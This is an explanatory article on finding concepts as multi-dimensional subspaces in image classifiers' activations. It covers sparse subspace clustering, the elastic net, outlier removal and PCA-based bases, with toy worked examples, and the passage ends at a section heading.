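# Concepts as multi-channel subspaces of a neural network, found by subspace clustering and principal components

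## What does it mean for a concept to span several channels?

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "police van" or "golden retriever". It computes these scores through layers of unlabeled numbers. Researchers in concept discovery, a branch of explainable AI, search those layers for patterns that a person could name, such as a wheel, a stripe or a basketball shirt. They then measure how much each pattern matters for a class.

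Most concept discovery methods look for one direction per concept, meaning a fixed combination of numbers that is present in an image to a greater or lesser degree. In *Sparse Subspace Clustering for Concept Discovery (SSCCD)*, Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff (2022) proposed a looser definition, in which a concept is a subspace, a flat region with several dimensions that can draw on many of a layer's numbers at once.

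### From an image to feature vectors

Each filter in a convolutional network is a small block of learned weights that slides over the image, or over the previous layer's output, and computes one number at each position. The number is large where the input matches the filter's pattern and small or zero elsewhere. The numbers from one filter form a grid called a channel. A layer with F filters produces F channels of the same height H and width W, or H × W × F numbers in all.

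The convolutional layers of ResNet50, a standard classifier in this literature, turn the usual 224×224-pixel image into 2,048 channels on a 7×7 grid. Each cell lines up with a patch of the image 32 pixels wide, but after so many layers its values depend on a much larger area around that patch.

One can read this block of numbers channel by channel, as 2,048 small heatmaps, or cell by cell. The 2,048 channel values at a single cell, listed in order, form a feature vector, written φ. One image gives 49 of these vectors, each a point in a 2,048-dimensional feature space. An earlier layer gives a finer grid. In some experiments with ResNet50, Vielhaben and her co-authors used the second-to-last block, which has 14×14 cells and so gives 196 feature vectors per image.

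Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020) point out in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* that vectors from different cells are comparable because the network applies the same filters at every position. A wheel in the lower left and a wheel in the lower right should produce vectors that are close together in feature space. The definitions below can therefore ignore location and treat a concept as a structure in feature space. We can look up afterwards where the concept appears in a given image.

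### Span, projection and principal components

Three dimensions are easier to picture than 2,048, so suppose a toy network has only three channels. The first responds to woven fabric, the second to red and the third to blue. A patch of red shirt might give the feature vector (2, 2, 0), a patch of blue shirt (2, 0, 2) and a patch of purple shirt (2, 1, 1).

The span of a set of vectors is every point you can reach by stretching, shrinking, flipping and adding them. One vector spans a line through the origin, and two vectors that point along different lines span a plane through it. Such lines and planes, and their higher-dimensional counterparts, are called subspaces. The dimension of a subspace is the smallest number of vectors that spans it, and a set of that size that spans it is called a basis. The purple shirt is half the red one plus half the blue one, so all three shirts lie in one plane.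 In that plane, the first number always equals the sum of the other two, so the plane involves all three channels and doesn't contain the axis of any of them.

A patch with the vector (5, 1, 1) is off the plane, since 5 is not 1 + 1. Its projection is the nearest point on the plane, (4, 2, 2), which represents a strong purple shirt. Projecting that point again leaves it unchanged, because it is already on the plane. The remainder, (1, −1, −1), is perpendicular to the plane. Projection thus splits a vector into a part in the subspace and a part perpendicular to it.

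Principal component analysis (PCA) does the reverse and finds a subspace from a cloud of vectors. It first finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. For example, the vectors might come from many shirt patches, as many reddish as bluish, that vary more in strength than in colour. The first component then points along (2, 1, 1), which represents overall strength, and the second points along (0, 1, −1), which represents redness against blueness. No variation remains for a third, so two components describe every shirt in the toy example exactly.

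### Four definitions of a concept

A year after SSCCD, the same team published a fuller method in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff, 2023). The paper orders the available definitions of a concept from most to least restrictive.

The narrowest definition equates a concept with a single channel, which is an axis of feature space, a vector with a 1 in one position and 0 everywhere else. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) used this definition and scored each channel by how well its strongest responses overlapped with image regions that people had labelled "lamp", "wheel" or "sky". The definition keeps explanations short, and there is evidence that individual channels are worth studying.

 

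Bau's team randomly rotated the axes of the 256 channels in one layer of AlexNet, an early classifier. The rotation lost no information, since the rest of the network could undo it, but the number of distinct concepts that matched a single axis fell by 80%. Training therefore seems to align some concepts with single channels. But Bau and colleagues also note that a concept often aligns with a combination of several channels, and the single-channel definition doesn't cover this case. In the toy network, for example, no single channel represents "shirt", and the fabric channel also responds to curtains.

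The second definition allows a concept to be any mixture of channels, provided that all the concepts are orthogonal to one another. PCA on the feature vectors of a class produces such a set. It is also one setting of ICE, the method of Zhang and colleagues, which factorises the table of feature vectors into a few directions and a score for each direction at each cell. The orthogonality requirement is a problem because related concepts, such as a dog's head and a dog's flank, have a good deal in common, and nothing in ordinary training makes their directions perpendicular. Bau Lab's *Geometry of Distributed Representations* likewise observes that feature vectors in general neither match single neurons nor meet at right angles.

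If concept directions don't have to be perpendicular to each other, a concept can be any direction. The best-known method for finding such directions is TCAV, introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017). It trains a linear classifier to separate a user's examples of a concept from random images, takes the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, and checks whether a small step along it raises the class score. The paper found that related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, often have directions far from perpendicular, which the second definition would have ruled out. TCAV requires a person to choose the concept first. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) removes that requirement with ACE, which cuts images into segments, clusters the segments by their activations and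 scores each cluster with TCAV. On basketball images, ACE ranked the players' jerseys above the ball. ICE later replaced ACE's clustering with matrix factorisation, and its preferred version, which allows no negative numbers, also produces directions at arbitrary angles.

The sparse autoencoder (SAE) also belongs in this group. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) calls it the most widely used tool for decomposing activations. An SAE is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation as a weighted sum of a few of them. Each direction stands for one candidate concept.

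The loosest definition, and the one that SSCCD and MCD adopt, replaces the direction with a subspace. Formally, concept number l is

C^l = span{c₁^l, …, c_d^l},

where the c's are basis vectors in feature space and the dimension d may differ from concept to concept. Setting d = 1 gives back the earlier definitions. The subspaces may lean towards one another at any angle, though MCD assumes that no two of them share a direction. In the 2023 experiments d averaged about 44, so "several" can mean dozens, still a small fraction of 2,048.

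Spanning several channels is different from having several dimensions. A concept spans several channels if its vectors have more than one non-zero entry, which is true even of a single slanted direction. It has several dimensions only if describing it takes more than one such vector. The toy shirts need three channels and two dimensions.

Vielhaben and colleagues model concepts as linear subspaces rather than more general curved shapes. They argue that linear subspaces are the most general structure that a ResNet can separate after its last convolutional layer, because it then only averages the feature vectors over the grid and takes a weighted sum for each class. This argument does not apply to earlier layers, because non-linear steps follow them.

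SSCCD defined concepts as multi-dimensional a year before the MCD paper, which Fel and colleagues credit as the first interpretability work they know of to do so. Vision scientists had used a similar idea since about 2000, when they used independent subspace analysis to learn features from natural images, with each feature a subspace instead of a single filter.

### The case for several dimensions

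Instances of one concept can differ in ways that a single direction doesn't capture. In the toy network, the best single direction for "shirt" is (2, 1, 1), and the red, blue and purple shirts all give the same reading along it, about 2.45. This reading measures how much shirt there is but doesn't distinguish the three shirts. Readings along the second direction, (0, 1, −1), do distinguish them, at about 1.41 for red, −1.41 for blue and 0 for purple.

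Vielhaben and colleagues make the argument with real basketball images. PCA created separate vectors for shirts of different colours, while their subspace method grouped the shirts into one concept. PCA did far better on golden retrievers, which look much more alike, though it still found two separate directions for the nose. This contrast is expected if the extra dimensions hold variation within a concept. It also suggests that the extra dimensions add little for concepts without much variation.

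Some concepts cannot fit on a line. *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations* (2025) gives the example of hue, which runs from red through green and blue back to red. This forms a circle, which needs two dimensions. If the circle were projected onto one direction, two different hues would share almost every value. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports similar circles in language models for the days of the week and the months of the year, and shows that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use them in calendar arithmetic.

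Fel and colleagues found the same loss in DINOv3, a large vision model, when they compared small groups of directions with the nearest single SAE direction inside each group. The single direction captured variation along one axis of the concept and lost the rest.

### The case for one

A single direction is much easier to work with. It gives each image one signed number, so a user can rank images by it. It is also easy to test. Kim and colleagues retrain a direction, typically 500 times, against fresh random images and discard it if the resulting scores do not differ reliably from chance. A single direction is also easy to use for steering, which means pushing a network's activations towards a concept and watching the output change. Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues note in *MAxBench* (2026) that one direction is often enough for yes-or-no concepts in language models, such as whether to refuse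 a request.

With a subspace, each of these operations requires a further choice, such as which direction to step along. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) describes a subspace as a group of infinitely many features under one higher-level concept, which captures both the attraction and the difficulty. The basis is also arbitrary, because rotating it within the subspace changes the coordinates but not the subspace itself.

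A more serious worry is that a subspace can contain unrelated features. Any ten feature vectors, however unrelated, lie in some subspace of at most ten dimensions. Adding a third dimension to the shirt plane would make it fill the whole toy feature space, so grass, sky and faces would all count as shirt. Vielhaben and colleagues acknowledge that one huge subspace could cover most of what the classifier uses and explain nothing. A multi-dimensional concept is informative only if it contains many vectors in few dimensions and excludes other concepts.

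Even a subspace that contains all the information about a concept may not be the only one that does. In *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026) used two standard estimators to look for the gender subspace in BERT, a language model. Both subspaces kept all the gender information that a linear classifier could read from the full representation, but one left a substantial amount outside the subspace as well. It would be a mistake to call either one "the" gender subspace. These checks need labelled examples, which are not readily available to a method that discovers concepts without labels.

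The broadest comparison so far comes from language models and gives the subspace view qualified support. Appapogu and colleagues tested ten methods on six varied concepts, including animals, countries and days of the week, by steering a model with points drawn from the shape each method recovered. On the smallest model, Gemma-3-1B, the better of two single-direction methods scored 1.04 out of 2, while the subspace methods that fitted one region to the concept's examples scored between 1.54 and 1.59. Those subspaces were affine, so they could sit away from the origin, centred on the concept's average activation. Much of the gain came from that offset. Points scattered evenly around the average, with no chosen directions, scored 1.39, although this method did substantially worse on the other three models. The subspaces of SSCCD and MCD pass through the origin, so the result favours using several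 dimensions for varied concepts but doesn't specifically support subspaces of this form.

Both methods use the looser definition despite its risk, and rely on the data to keep the subspaces small. The pipeline collects feature vectors from a chosen set of images and groups them by sparse subspace clustering, so that vectors from the same subspace end up together. It runs PCA on each group to obtain a basis. It then measures how strongly each concept is present at each place in a new image, and calculates how much each concept contributes to the class score.

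## How does sparse subspace clustering sort feature vectors into groups?

We could use PCA to find the concept subspaces if we knew which feature vectors belonged to each, or assign each vector to its nearest subspace if we knew the subspaces, but we start with neither. Sparse subspace clustering (SSC) finds the groups first, by working out which vectors can be combined to reconstruct which others.

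A standard clustering method such as k-means instead groups vectors that lie close together. It places k centres to minimise the total squared distance from each vector to its nearest centre. But distance is a poor guide to which subspace a vector belongs to. In the toy network, a faint purple shirt at (2, 1, 1) and a strong one at (20, 10, 10) are far apart but on the same line. The vectors for faint patches of two unrelated concepts both lie near the origin, and so near each other.

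### Building each vector from the others

The user first chooses a set of images, for example the training images of one class. Vielhaben and colleagues draw a random sample of n feature vectors from the cells of those images and place them side by side as the columns of a matrix Φ. For each vector φ_i they then look for a list of coefficients r_i that satisfies

φ_i = Φr_i, with r_ii = 0.

The list has one coefficient for each sampled vector, and the condition r_ii = 0 rules out the trivial solution of representing φ_i by itself. The n lists, placed side by side, form an n × n matrix R called the self-representation.

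With many more vectors than dimensions, this equation usually has infinitely many solutions. SSC looks for a sparse solution, one with few non-zero coefficients. A vector in a d-dimensional subspace needs at most d others from that subspace, while building it from vectors elsewhere generally takes more. The sparsest solution should therefore use vectors from the same subspace. Elhamifar and Vidal (2012) applied SSC to moving objects in video and to photographs of faces in *Sparse Subspace Clustering*.

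Finding the sparsest solution is computationally intractable in general. Elhamifar and Vidal minimise the ℓ1 norm instead, which is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients:

minimise ‖r_i‖₁ subject to φ_i = Φr_i and r_ii = 0.

Standard software solves this problem efficiently, and the answer usually has most of its coefficients at exactly zero.

Five points are enough to see it work. The points (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0) lie in a plane, and (0, 1, 1) and (0, 4, 4) lie on a line that crosses the plane at the origin. The cheapest way to build each point from the other four is:

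- (1, 0, 0) = (1, 1, 0) − (0, 1, 0)
- (0, 1, 0) = (1, 1, 0) − (1, 0, 0)
- (1, 1, 0) = (1, 0, 0) + (0, 1, 0)
- (0, 1, 1) = ¼ × (0, 4, 4)
- (0, 4, 4) = 4 × (0, 1, 1)

Each point's combination includes only points from its own subspace. Only the two points on the line have a non-zero third coordinate, so a point in the plane could use them only in amounts that cancel, which would raise the ℓ1 norm for no gain. Similarly, the multiple of (0, 4, 4) that gives (0, 1, 1) its third coordinate also gives it the correct first two, so no points from the plane are needed.

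K-means with two centres groups these points incorrectly. It minimizes the total squared distance from the points to their centres, and the lowest total, 2.5, comes from putting (0, 1, 1) with the three points of the plane and leaving (0, 4, 4) alone. The correct division has a total of 10.3 because the two points on the line are so far apart. Rescaling all five points to length 1 doesn't help much. The two points on the line then coincide, but the best k-means answer groups (0, 1, 0) with them, for a total of 0.68 compared with 1.06 for the correct division.

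### From coefficients to groups

The coefficients say which vectors help to build which, but they are not yet groups. Vielhaben and colleagues follow the usual SSC recipe and compute an affinity matrix

W = |R| + |Rᵀ|,

where the bars replace each entry by its absolute value and Rᵀ is R with rows and columns swapped. The affinity of two vectors is thus the size of the first one's coefficient in the second one's list, plus the reverse. The sum is needed because φ_i may draw on φ_j when φ_j doesn't draw on φ_i. In the example, each pair of points in the plane has affinity 2, the pair on the line has affinity 4.25, and every pair across the two has affinity 0.

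W defines a graph with one node per vector and a link between two vectors wherever their affinity is above zero. If every link stays within a subspace, and links connect all the vectors in each subspace, directly or through other vectors, then the connected pieces of the graph are the groups. Real data also give some links between subspaces, so the next step, spectral clustering, looks for groups with strong links inside them and weak links between them.

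Spectral clustering works with the normalised Laplacian of the graph,

L = I − D^(−1/2) W D^(−1/2),

where I is the identity matrix and D is a diagonal matrix that holds each node's total affinity. An eigenvector of L is a vector that L only stretches, and its eigenvalue is the factor of the stretch. L has exactly one zero eigenvalue for each connected piece of the graph. In the five-point example the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 1.5, 1.5 and 2, so there are two pieces.

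Weak links between the pieces turn some of the zeros into small positive numbers. The usual estimate of the number of groups is then the number of eigenvalues below the largest gap in the sorted list. In the example, the largest gap is between the second eigenvalue, 0, and the third, 1.5, which again gives two groups.

Once the number of groups n_c is fixed, the algorithm takes the n_c eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues. Each feature vector has one entry in each eigenvector, and these n_c entries become its new coordinates. The algorithm rescales each vector of coordinates to length 1 and runs k-means on the results. K-means suits this step because distance in the new coordinates reflects links in the graph. In the example, the three points of the plane all get the same coordinates, and the two points of the line share a different set.

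### Tolerating noise

Feature vectors from a real network never lie exactly in a low-dimensional subspace, so an exact equation is too strict. Elhamifar and Vidal already had a version that allows a small misfit. SSCCD and MCD take theirs from You, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Oracle Based Active Set Algorithm for Scalable Elastic Net Subspace Clustering*, where the quantity to minimise for each vector is

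λ‖r_i‖₁ + ((1 − λ)/2)‖r_i‖₂² + (γ/2)‖φ_i − Φr_i‖₂², with r_ii = 0.

The last term is the squared length of the misfit, and a larger γ makes the fit closer. The other two terms form the elastic net, which mixes the ℓ1 norm and the sum of squared coefficients in proportions set by λ, a number between 0 and 1. The ℓ1 part keeps the number of links small. The squared part spreads weight over similar vectors. For example, if two vectors are identical, giving each a coefficient of ½ makes the sum of squares ½, while giving just one of them a coefficient of 1 makes it 1. At λ = 1 the squared part vanishes and the method is SSC with tolerance for noise, while at λ = 0 the method links almost every vector to every other.

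This mixture involves a trade-off. When there are few links, most are likely to be correct, but a subspace may split into separate pieces. Adding links keeps each subspace connected, but more of the links then join different subspaces.

Vielhaben and colleagues considered two alternatives. They judged the original SSC robust against noise and outliers but too slow for large samples. Orthogonal matching pursuit, a greedy method that adds one vector at a time to the representation, is fast, but they rejected it as not robust against noise and unsuited to their way of removing outliers. You and colleagues' own comparison, in which they tuned each method for accuracy and set a memory limit of 16 GB, supports both judgements:

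| Method | Accuracy on 7,200 object photographs | Accuracy on 70,000 handwritten digits | Time for the digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal matching pursuit | 33.6% | 46.8% | 24 min |
| SSC, solver from its inventors | 57.1% | out of memory | – |
| SSC, faster solver | 53.8% | 92.5% | 1,350 min |
| Elastic net | 69.2% | 93.8% | 28 min |

The method is fast because its solver works on a small active set of candidate vectors. It solves the problem for those, uses the result to find which other vectors could receive a non-zero coefficient, and repeats until the set stops growing. None of these datasets consists of activations from a trained classifier, so the accuracies are weak evidence of how well the method sorts concepts.

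It's also unclear whether SSCCD used the full elastic net. In the appendix of the SSCCD paper, Vielhaben and colleagues set τ, which they describe as a parameter of the elastic-net penalty, to 1.0. If τ is the λ of the formula above, as their description suggests, the squared term drops out. SSCCD would then have gained the fast solver, which You and colleagues show also works at λ = 1 with minor changes, but it would have lacked the extra links that hold a subspace together.

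Allowing for noise creates a weak, incorrect link between the plane and the line even in the five-point example. With all points at length 1, λ = 1 and γ = 10, the optimal representation of (0, 1, 0) has a small error and puts a total weight of 0.14 on the line. Its coefficients for the other two points of the plane are much larger, at 0.93 and 0.56 in absolute value. Spectral clustering still finds the two groups, because separating the plane from the line removes only 0.14 of affinity, while any other division removes at least 1.8.

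### Removing outliers

Some feature vectors belong to no concept. *A geometric analysis of subspace clustering with outliers* (Soltanolkotabi and Candès, 2012) showed that these outliers can be detected from the ℓ1 norm of the coefficients that express each vector as a combination of the others. A vector of length 1 in a well-sampled d-dimensional subspace can be expressed with a norm of order √d or less, while a random one in F dimensions requires a norm of order √F. For a 44-dimensional concept, the average size in MCD, and the 2,048 channels of ResNet50, the two square roots are about 7 and 45. This gap is wide enough that a fixed threshold on the norm provably finds all the outliers, even when they far outnumber the other vectors.

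Vielhaben and colleagues cite this result but change the rule. They set a "percentile threshold" of 0.75, which presumably drops the quarter of the vectors with the largest norms. They then recompute the self-representation for the rest, since some of these may have drawn on the dropped vectors. Unlike a fixed threshold, which removes nothing from clean data, a percentile always removes the same share. If fewer than a quarter of the vectors are outliers, the rule discards good ones, probably including those from cells on the border between two concepts.

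The guarantee also doesn't carry over neatly because it assumes that outliers spread evenly over all directions. ResNet50's last block ends by setting negative values to zero, so its feature vectors occupy only a tiny part of feature space, and the outliers among them need not look random.

Second, the test assumes vectors of equal length. In the unscaled five-point example, the test would remove (0, 4, 4) first, because its length gives it the largest norm, 4. At length 1, its norm falls to 1. The analysis by You and colleagues also assumes unit length, but Vielhaben and colleagues' description of the step doesn't mention rescaling.

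### Settings and cost

Vielhaben and colleagues set γ to 10 in all their experiments. They report that values from 5 to 50 made little difference and that they chose 10 because it minimised computing time. They chose the outlier threshold by trial and error and report no similar check for it, although it determines how much of the data the concepts have to cover.

Comparing every vector with every other takes the most computing resources. For ResNet50's last layer, 400 images with 49 cells each give 19,600 feature vectors, so the coefficient matrix R has 19,600², or about 384 million, entries. Storing them all at eight bytes each would take about 3 GB, and twice as many images would need four times as much. Most of the entries are zero, so a program can store only the non-zero ones. In the digit experiment by You and colleagues, each vector had about 27 non-zero coefficients on average. At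 that rate, the program would store only about half a million entries for R.

The SSCCD experiments used roughly 20,000 feature vectors for each layer. For the final block of ResNet50, these were 80% of the vectors from eight batches of 64 images. Earlier layers have four times as many cells per image, so two batches gave the same number.

*Scalable and Robust Sparse Subspace Clustering Using Randomized Clustering and Multilayer Graphs* (2018) represents every point with a small set of anchor points instead of the whole sample, so the number of coefficients grows with the number of points rather than with its square.

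### When the links stay inside one subspace

The simplest guarantee is for independent subspaces, whose dimensions add up to the dimension of the space they span together. The plane and the line above are independent, since 2 + 1 = 3. Elhamifar and Vidal proved that minimising the ℓ1 norm then links each point only to points in the same subspace, whatever the angles between the subspaces, as long as the points in each subspace span it.

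Independence is plausible for concepts because MCD found about five per class with 44 dimensions each, or some 220 dimensions out of 2,048. However, this theorem requires noise-free points to be represented exactly. The five points satisfy all its conditions, but a wrong link appeared as soon as the objective allowed a misfit.

Elhamifar and Vidal's other guarantee covers subspaces that are merely disjoint, so that each pair meets only at the origin. Three lines in a plane are disjoint but not independent. Here angles matter. The smallest principal angle θ between two subspaces is the smallest angle between any vector in one and any vector in the other. For points of length 1, the links from a d-dimensional subspace are all correct if

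σ > √d · cos θ

for the smallest θ between it and any other subspace. The number σ measures how well the points cover the subspace: take the best set of d points, and σ is the smallest singular value of the matrix they form. It is 1 if those points are at right angles to one another and close to 0 if they nearly lie in fewer than d dimensions.

Since σ can't exceed 1, cos θ has to be below 1/√d. For 44 dimensions, that means an angle of more than 81°. Real concepts seem to be closer together than that. The root mean square of all the principal angles between two MCD concepts of the same class averages 1.19 radians, or 68°, and the smallest angle between two concepts can't be larger than their root mean square.

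SSC can succeed on data that fails this test, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. In Elhamifar and Vidal's video data, each moving object gives a subspace of at most four dimensions, so the test would require angles of more than 60°. The angles were all below 10°, yet SSC misplaced only 2.2% of the points on average when given the number of objects. But those points lay almost perfectly in their subspaces, which nobody has shown for feature vectors.

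Soltanolkotabi and Candès weakened the conditions considerably. Their first theorem compares two quantities, the inradius and the incoherence, for points of length 1. The inradius measures how spread out a subspace's points are. For each point, it is the radius of the largest ball that fits inside the smallest convex shape containing the subspace's other points and their negatives. The incoherence depends on each point's dual direction. This is the direction of the vector in the point's subspace that has the largest dot product with the point, among vectors whose dot products with the subspace's other points stay between −1 and 1. The incoherence is the largest cosine between any of these dual directions and any point outside the subspace. If the incoherence is smaller than the smallest inradius, all links from that subspace are correct.

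The paper illustrates how the method can fail when the points in a subspace are poorly spread out. Suppose nearly all the points of a plane lie close to one line, and one point lies at right angles to it. Writing this point as a combination of the others takes very large coefficients, so using points from another subspace may well take smaller ones.

Their second theorem replaces the smallest angle with an average over all principal angles, for points scattered at random in each subspace. SSC can then link points correctly even if two subspaces share some directions, as long as the remaining angles are large enough. A third theorem assumes the subspaces are random too. For five subspaces and 19,600 vectors in 2,048 dimensions, with the paper's constant for densely sampled subspaces, it guarantees correct links up to about 12 dimensions per subspace, well short of 44. But in simulations, Soltanolkotabi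 and Candès found that a closely related bound was eight to ten times too strict, so random 44-dimensional subspaces would probably pass.

Concepts from one class aren't random subspaces. Random subspaces of that size would have a typical angle of about 83°, compared with 68° in MCD. Feature vectors are also unlikely to be evenly spread inside their subspaces. They have no negative entries, so the members of a concept tend to bunch around their average direction, and this kind of skew makes the inradius small.

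Vielhaben and colleagues cite these results as support for SSC but don't check whether activations meet their conditions. Checking is hard because computing the inradius is NP-hard in general, so no efficient method is known, although Soltanolkotabi and Candès mention a related test that is tractable. A condition from You and colleagues needs good coverage only near each point's dual direction. It can be computed once the correct groups are known, but in concept discovery they aren't known. Checking the groups that SSC finds would show whether they are consistent with the theory, but not whether they are correct.

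SSC's most basic assumption is that feature vectors lie near a few low-dimensional subspaces. It will return groups even if that assumption is false.

### Correct links can still give too many groups

Even if every link is correct, the groups can still be wrong, because the links may not connect all the members of a subspace. In *Graph Connectivity in Sparse Subspace Clustering*, Nasihatkon and Hartley (2011) proved that the members are connected in subspaces of two and three dimensions, and gave a counterexample for higher dimensions.

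In an example from the 2018 paper on anchor points, each of two subspaces contains 160 points, which lie near two circles at right angles. The method's penalty is lowest when it builds each point from neighbours on the same circle, so no link runs from one circle to another, and the graph splits into four pieces instead of two. When the method could use only 50 of the 320 points as building blocks, more points had to share the same ones, and the graph had the correct two pieces.

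Uneven data cause trouble in low dimensions too. *Unbiased Sparse Subspace Clustering By Selective Pursuit* (2016) shows two bunches of points in one two-dimensional subspace that are almost disconnected. The graph is still connected, as Nasihatkon and Hartley proved, but the links between the bunches are so weak that spectral clustering may put each bunch in its own group.

Concepts, with 44 dimensions, are far beyond the range of the connectivity proof, and feature vectors from natural images are likely to form bunches. If red shirts are easy to build from other red shirts, and blue shirts from other blue shirts, SSC may return two shirt concepts instead of one. PCA split concepts this way on the basketball images, but SSC did not.

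How often the problem occurs in practice is unclear. Elhamifar and Vidal reported that the points of one subspace always formed a single piece in their extensive experiments. They still proposed an extra penalty that pushes all the points to share a few building blocks, and warned that too strong a penalty links different subspaces. They also considered merging pieces whose subspaces are at a small angle, but noted that the result can depend heavily on the chosen angle and dimension.

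In *Graph Connectivity in Noisy Sparse Subspace Clustering*, Wang, Wang and Singh (2015) proved that a simple post-processing step gives exactly the right groups, even with noise and in more than three dimensions, if the arrangement of the points meets certain conditions. SSCCD and MCD do not include this step. Their only protection is the squared term of the elastic net, which may have been switched off.

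### How many groups?

The gap rule works on clean data, but Elhamifar and Vidal say it is often unreliable on noisy data. In their comparisons, they gave every algorithm the correct number of groups. Vielhaben and colleagues had the same problem with police vans in VGG16, another standard image classifier, where the largest gap gave only two concepts. For most of the SSCCD experiments, they set the number to five in advance. In MCD, they usually increased the number until the concepts covered half of what the classifier uses for the class, which took 4.8 concepts on average.

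The number of concepts chosen affects what a user would conclude about the network. With five concepts each, SSCCD found emergency lights as a separate concept in ResNet50 but not in VGG16, which the paper interprets as a hint that the two networks follow different strategies. An appendix reports results for VGG16 with two to seven concepts, using the same self-representation throughout. As the number rises, new concepts appear and old ones split, and with more than five, emergency lights appear in VGG16 as well. The difference between the networks therefore partly reflects where spectral clustering makes its first cuts. Because the computationally demanding step doesn't have to be repeated, a user can try several numbers with little extra computation before drawing such a conclusion.

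*Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, 2025) keeps SSC but takes the number of groups from outside the network. Its method, HU-MCD, cuts each image into regions with a segmentation model, then sets the number of groups to the average number of regions per image. This is less arbitrary than presetting five groups, and it adapts to the class. But the average reflects the parts of a typical image, and a class whose images differ from one another can easily contain more concepts than any single image shows.

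## How does a group become a basis, and how is a new image read with it?

A group is a list of sampled feature vectors, and hardly any of them will recur exactly in a new image, so recognising the concept there requires the subspace in which the group lies. To find it, Vielhaben and colleagues run PCA on each group separately and keep the leading components as a basis. They then write each feature vector of the new image as a sum of parts, one for each concept plus a remainder.

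### How many components to keep

PCA starts from the group's covariance matrix, an F × F table of how each pair of channels varies together. The eigenvectors of this matrix are the principal components, and each eigenvalue is the group's variance along its component. The components have length 1, and those within a group are at right angles to one another. PCA runs on each group separately, so the components for shirts can be at any angle to the components for balls.

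With 2,048 channels there can be up to 2,048 components, and noise gives most of them some variance. SSCCD and MCD choose how many to keep with a rule named after Fukunaga and Olsen, who wrote *An Algorithm for Finding Intrinsic Dimensionality of Data* (1971). They apply it with the Python package scikit-dimension, whose documentation for *skdim.id.lPCA* defines the rule as counting the eigenvalues that exceed a set fraction of the largest one, 0.05 by default. SSCCD and MCD presumably use this default, since their papers name the rule and the package but give no fraction.

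Suppose a group has the eigenvalues 10, 4, 1.2, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.05. The cut-off is 5% of 10, or 0.5, so the concept gets four dimensions. A fraction of 10% would give three, and 1% would give six.

Trunk (1971) objected to this freedom in *Comments on "An Algorithm for Finding Intrinsic Dimensionality of Data"*. In Fukunaga and Olsen's results, regions of five samples had one dimension under either a 1% or a 10% criterion. Regions of ten samples had three dimensions at 1% and two at 10%. Trunk found no rule in their paper for choosing among these values.

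SSCCD and MCD also differ from Fukunaga and Olsen in applying the rule to a whole group. Fukunaga and Olsen examined the data in many small subregions, to find the number of parameters that govern it. On a circle, for example, every short arc is nearly straight, so their method should find one dimension, while PCA on the whole circle finds two. The whole-group count is right for a basis, which has to span the whole group, but calling it the "intrinsic dimension" of the concept is misleading.

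Other rules could give quite different numbers of dimensions. Bac, Mirkes and colleagues (2021), in *scikit-dimension*, ran 19 estimators with default settings on 521 datasets. The range of estimated dimensions varied greatly between estimators, especially among the seven based on PCA. The Fukunaga–Olsen rule received top ratings for always returning a usable number, being unaffected by duplicated features, giving consistent results across similar datasets and running fast, but none of these tests shows that the number is right for a concept.

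The rule also doesn't guarantee that the basis covers any minimum share of a group's variance. In an extreme case, with one eigenvalue of 1 and a thousand of 0.04, it would keep one component, with 2.4% of the variance. MCD's average of 44 dimensions therefore depends on a default setting, and the papers don't report how much variance those dimensions retain.

### Subtracting the mean

PCA usually begins by subtracting the group's average vector, a step called centring, so it measures variation around that average instead of distance from the origin. The components of centred data describe a flat region that passes through the average but not necessarily through the origin, whereas a concept subspace in MCD passes through the origin by definition.

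The toy shirts show how centring can go wrong. Take a red shirt at (2, 2, 0), a blue one at (2, 0, 2) and a purple one at (2, 1, 1), all equally strong. Their average is (2, 1, 1), and subtracting it leaves (0, 1, −1), (0, −1, 1) and (0, 0, 0). Centred PCA finds a single component along (0, 1, −1), which represents redness against blueness. The line through the origin in that direction contains none of the three shirts. The purple shirt is perpendicular to it, so a method that kept this component and discarded the average would fail to detect the purple shirt. PCA without centring finds two components, along (2, 1, 1) and (0, 1, −1), and their plane contains all three shirts.

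The problem goes away if the shirts also vary in strength, because their deviations from the average then span the whole plane. More generally, if PCA keeps every component with any variance, centring loses at most one dimension, the direction of the average, and it loses nothing if the deviations already span that direction. But the lost dimension can hold much of what the members have in common.

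Neither the SSCCD paper nor the MCD paper says whether the basis comes from centred data, and neither do Grobrügge and colleagues when they describe the same step for HU-MCD. The number of dimensions does come from centred data. In the package's source code, as edited by its developer, j-bac (2022), the routine fits the PCA class of scikit-learn, a machine learning library, and counts the eigenvalues it returns. The documentation of scikit-learn's *PCA* states that the class centres its input. The basis may come from the same kind of PCA, since that would make the simplest program, but this is a guess, and the code released with MCD would show whether it is right.

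Centring can greatly change the number of dimensions, because the cut-off depends on the largest eigenvalue. Suppose the centred eigenvalues are 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, and the average vector has length 5 and is perpendicular to all four components. With centring, the cut-off is 0.05 and the concept has four dimensions. Without it, the average contributes an eigenvalue of 25 and the cut-off rises to 1.25, leaving only the direction of the average. Feature vectors with no negative entries tend to have a large average, so a program that mixes the two versions can easily give wrong results.

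PCA without centring matches SSC, which builds each vector by adding and scaling others and so looks for subspaces through the origin. PCA with centring gives a flat region with its own offset, which may describe a concept better, as the steering tests on language models by Appapogu and colleagues suggest. But then a feature vector is no longer simply a sum of concept parts, because the method also needs a rule for sharing out the offsets.

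### Splitting a feature vector

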